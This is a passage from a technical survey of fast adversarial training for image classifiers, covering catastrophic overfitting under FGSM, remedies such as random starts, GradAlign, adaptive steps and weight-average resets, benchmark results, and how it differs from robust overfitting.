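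f(θ, δ) = (1 + 3θ)δ − 4θδ²

For θ ≥ 0, the slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM always returns δ = 1, where the loss is 1 − θ. Training therefore keeps increasing θ.

| θ | Loss under FGSM | Robust loss φ | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.53 | 2.53 |

Up to θ = 0.2, FGSM finds the exact maximum and training lowers the robust loss. Beyond that, the loss peaks before δ = 1 and FGSM overshoots the peak. The robust loss starts to rise at θ = 1/3, while the training loss keeps falling at the same rate as before. Since the loss is concave in δ, PGD with small steps would find the peak, and training would settle near θ = 1/3.

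### Catastrophic overfitting

In deep networks, the same failure can happen suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named it catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) traced it to the error of the one-step attack, FGSM. FGSM finds the maximum exactly if the input gradient is constant over the perturbation set, so the paper measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the set around it.

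A ResNet-18 was trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For the first 22 epochs or so, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions.

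The collapse can also occur in a shallow network. In one with a single convolutional layer and four filters, one filter became an edge detector that amplifies small amounts of noise. Removing that filter raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups catastrophic overfitting with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. The perturbation itself may help the network identify the label, which would explain why accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy on clean ones.

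### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set could prevent the collapse. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The typical perturbation size per pixel comes from a formula derived by Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

| Training attack | Typical size per pixel | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
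|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | not applicable | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the set before training on it. This removed the variety inside the set, but accuracy was 50.64%, about the same as the 50.48% for ordinary PGD. They proposed instead that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, almost the same as the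 45.60% with random starts.

The corner experiment also shows that full-length perturbations are harmless if the attack chooses the right corner. Shortening the step lets FGSM solve a smaller problem more accurately, but this helps only to a limited extent. At ε = 10/255, robust accuracy fell to 0% when training with random starts. At 16/255, stopping before the collapse gave 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD.

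To keep the full step, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, for low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32/255, but differentiating through the input gradient made training about three times slower than FGSM training. GradAlign also prevented two-step PGD from collapsing at large budgets. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so the penalty was unnecessary.

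### Adapting the number and length of steps

Since the loss is nearly linear for much of training, a method could use extra attack steps only when the loss becomes less linear. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) detects this from the length of the perturbation. At each step, the attack finds the corner of the set of allowed perturbations that the gradient's signs point to, then moves part of the way there. The final perturbation is therefore a weighted average of corners. If no signs change between steps, all the corners are the same and the perturbation has the greatest possible Euclidean length, while every sign change makes it shorter.

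They define distortion as the ratio of this length to its maximum. If a two-step attack gives its two corners weights of 1/3 and 2/3, a pixel whose sign flips ends ε/3 from its original value instead of ε. If half the pixels flip, the distortion is √(1 − 4/9) ≈ 0.75. In the one-pixel example above, the distortion is 1 as long as FGSM is exact and drops to 1/3 once θ exceeds 0.2.

When a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM collapsed, the distortion of a two-step attack fell sharply, even though the attack fooled the network only 16% of the time. The training method measures distortion on the first few batches of each epoch. If distortion is below a threshold, the attack takes two more steps for the rest of the epoch, and otherwise the number of steps halves. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that training takes about as long as with one-step methods and does not collapse. Like FOSC, distortion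 cannot reveal a higher maximum elsewhere in the set, because it depends only on gradients along the attack's path.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) instead adapt the length of a single step. They found that a collapsed network can withstand FGSM at one perturbation size but fail at a smaller one, which they call epsilon overfitting. One network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy at a step of 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255.

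The warning signal PertAlign is the cosine between the input gradient that the attack uses and the input gradient at the perturbed image. The weight update already computes nearly all of the second gradient, so the signal adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

The same two gradients give an estimate of the best step length. If g is the gradient before a step of length α along its signs p, and g′ is the gradient after it, a quadratic approximation of the loss peaks at

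α* = α / (1 − p · g′/‖g‖₁)

In the one-pixel example at θ = 1, the gradient is 4 before the step and −4 after it, so a full step of 1 gives α* = 1/2, exactly where the loss peaks. SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, averages the ratio over recent batches and caps the result at 2ε. It then draws a random step for each pixel between zero and the capped value.

With PreActResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255, the accuracies under AutoAttack were:

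| Training method | PathMNIST (tissue images) | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM (larger random starts, no clipping) | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| AAER (penalises abnormal adversarial examples) | 1.89% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

Teymourian and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to more varied perturbations, but their ablation on PathMNIST suggests that step length matters more. Removing the random draw lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step length lowered it to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest allowed step almost throughout, so adapting the step matters mainly on datasets where the loss curves more easily.

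### Weights that drift while the loss stands still

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in FGSM training on CIFAR-10 by saving the weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

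Pan then measured the model along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. On paths measured after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. He concludes that the training loss does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

That conclusion may be too strong. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each label over the wrong classes and keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect model. If the measured loss includes this smoothing and is near 2, a 7.5% change is about a quarter of the loss that training could still remove. But robustness disappeared while the loss measured during training changed little, so the experiment does show a large rise in attack error.

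The remedy for collapse is to reset the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Training uses a one-step attack plus two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, resets raised mean accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.1% to 50.45% and reduced the number of collapsed runs from two of four to none, though only one of the four runs with resets enabled triggered any.

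This uses accurate attacks sparingly, running them once per epoch on 1,000 validation images instead of on every training batch. They still have to be accurate enough to detect a collapse. During one collapse, a three-step attack showed robust accuracy rising to 86%. The timing of the reset matters too. On one seed, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by an epoch and lowered final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%.

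Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, test robustness disappeared while validation accuracy under PGD stayed high. The resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. This limits the explanation, which assumes drift without a persistent direction, because the detailed measurements came from plain FGSM training.

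### The price of the last half point

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods using the same architecture, the same 100 epochs and no additional data. For every run they kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a late collapse does not necessarily show in the results. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at three seeds per method:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds |
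|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

Averaging the weights improved PGD training by 6.2 points and took about 1% more time. The one-step methods in the benchmark also use averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row. There, PGD leads LIET by only half a point and takes 2.7 times the computation. On CIFAR-100 the lead was 0.26 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet LIET was slightly ahead. Pan and Yao did not use the time saved by the one-step methods to train them for longer, so the benchmark doesn't show whether more weight updates would eliminate PGD's lead.

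Evaluation needs more accurate attacks than training does. LIET scored higher than PGD training with averaged weights under a 50-step PGD attack (55.97% versus 54.17%), but lower under AutoAttack. ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 47.19% under PGD but 32.46 ± 25.27% under AutoAttack. This spread would be consistent with two normal runs and one with accuracy of about 3% under AutoAttack and about 37% under PGD.

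### Robust overfitting is a different failure

In catastrophic overfitting, training fails to minimise φ, and the network loses its robustness even though the training metrics still look good. Robust overfitting, the late decline in robustness on new images that Rice and colleagues found, is a failure of generalisation, so a more accurate attack would not necessarily help. Running a strong attack on the training images can distinguish the two, because it should succeed on nearly all of them only after catastrophic overfitting.

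Robust overfitting is also more gradual. Between the best checkpoint and the end of PGD training, error on attacked test images rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, it rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the rise smoother but did not prevent it. Of the other remedies tried singly, only adding unlabelled data clearly beat stopping early, and only at some checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, PGD training that stopped early matched the 43.4% error published for TRADES, which means much of the apparent progress from newer training methods came from choosing a good checkpoint. Using spare computation for more weight updates can therefore reduce robustness.

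Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting may share some symptoms. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that networks lose features shared by several classes in both cases, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in catastrophic overfitting. But preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. With GradAlign, FGSM training ran for up to 200 epochs without collapsing, but training beyond 30 epochs slightly reduced robustness on the test set.
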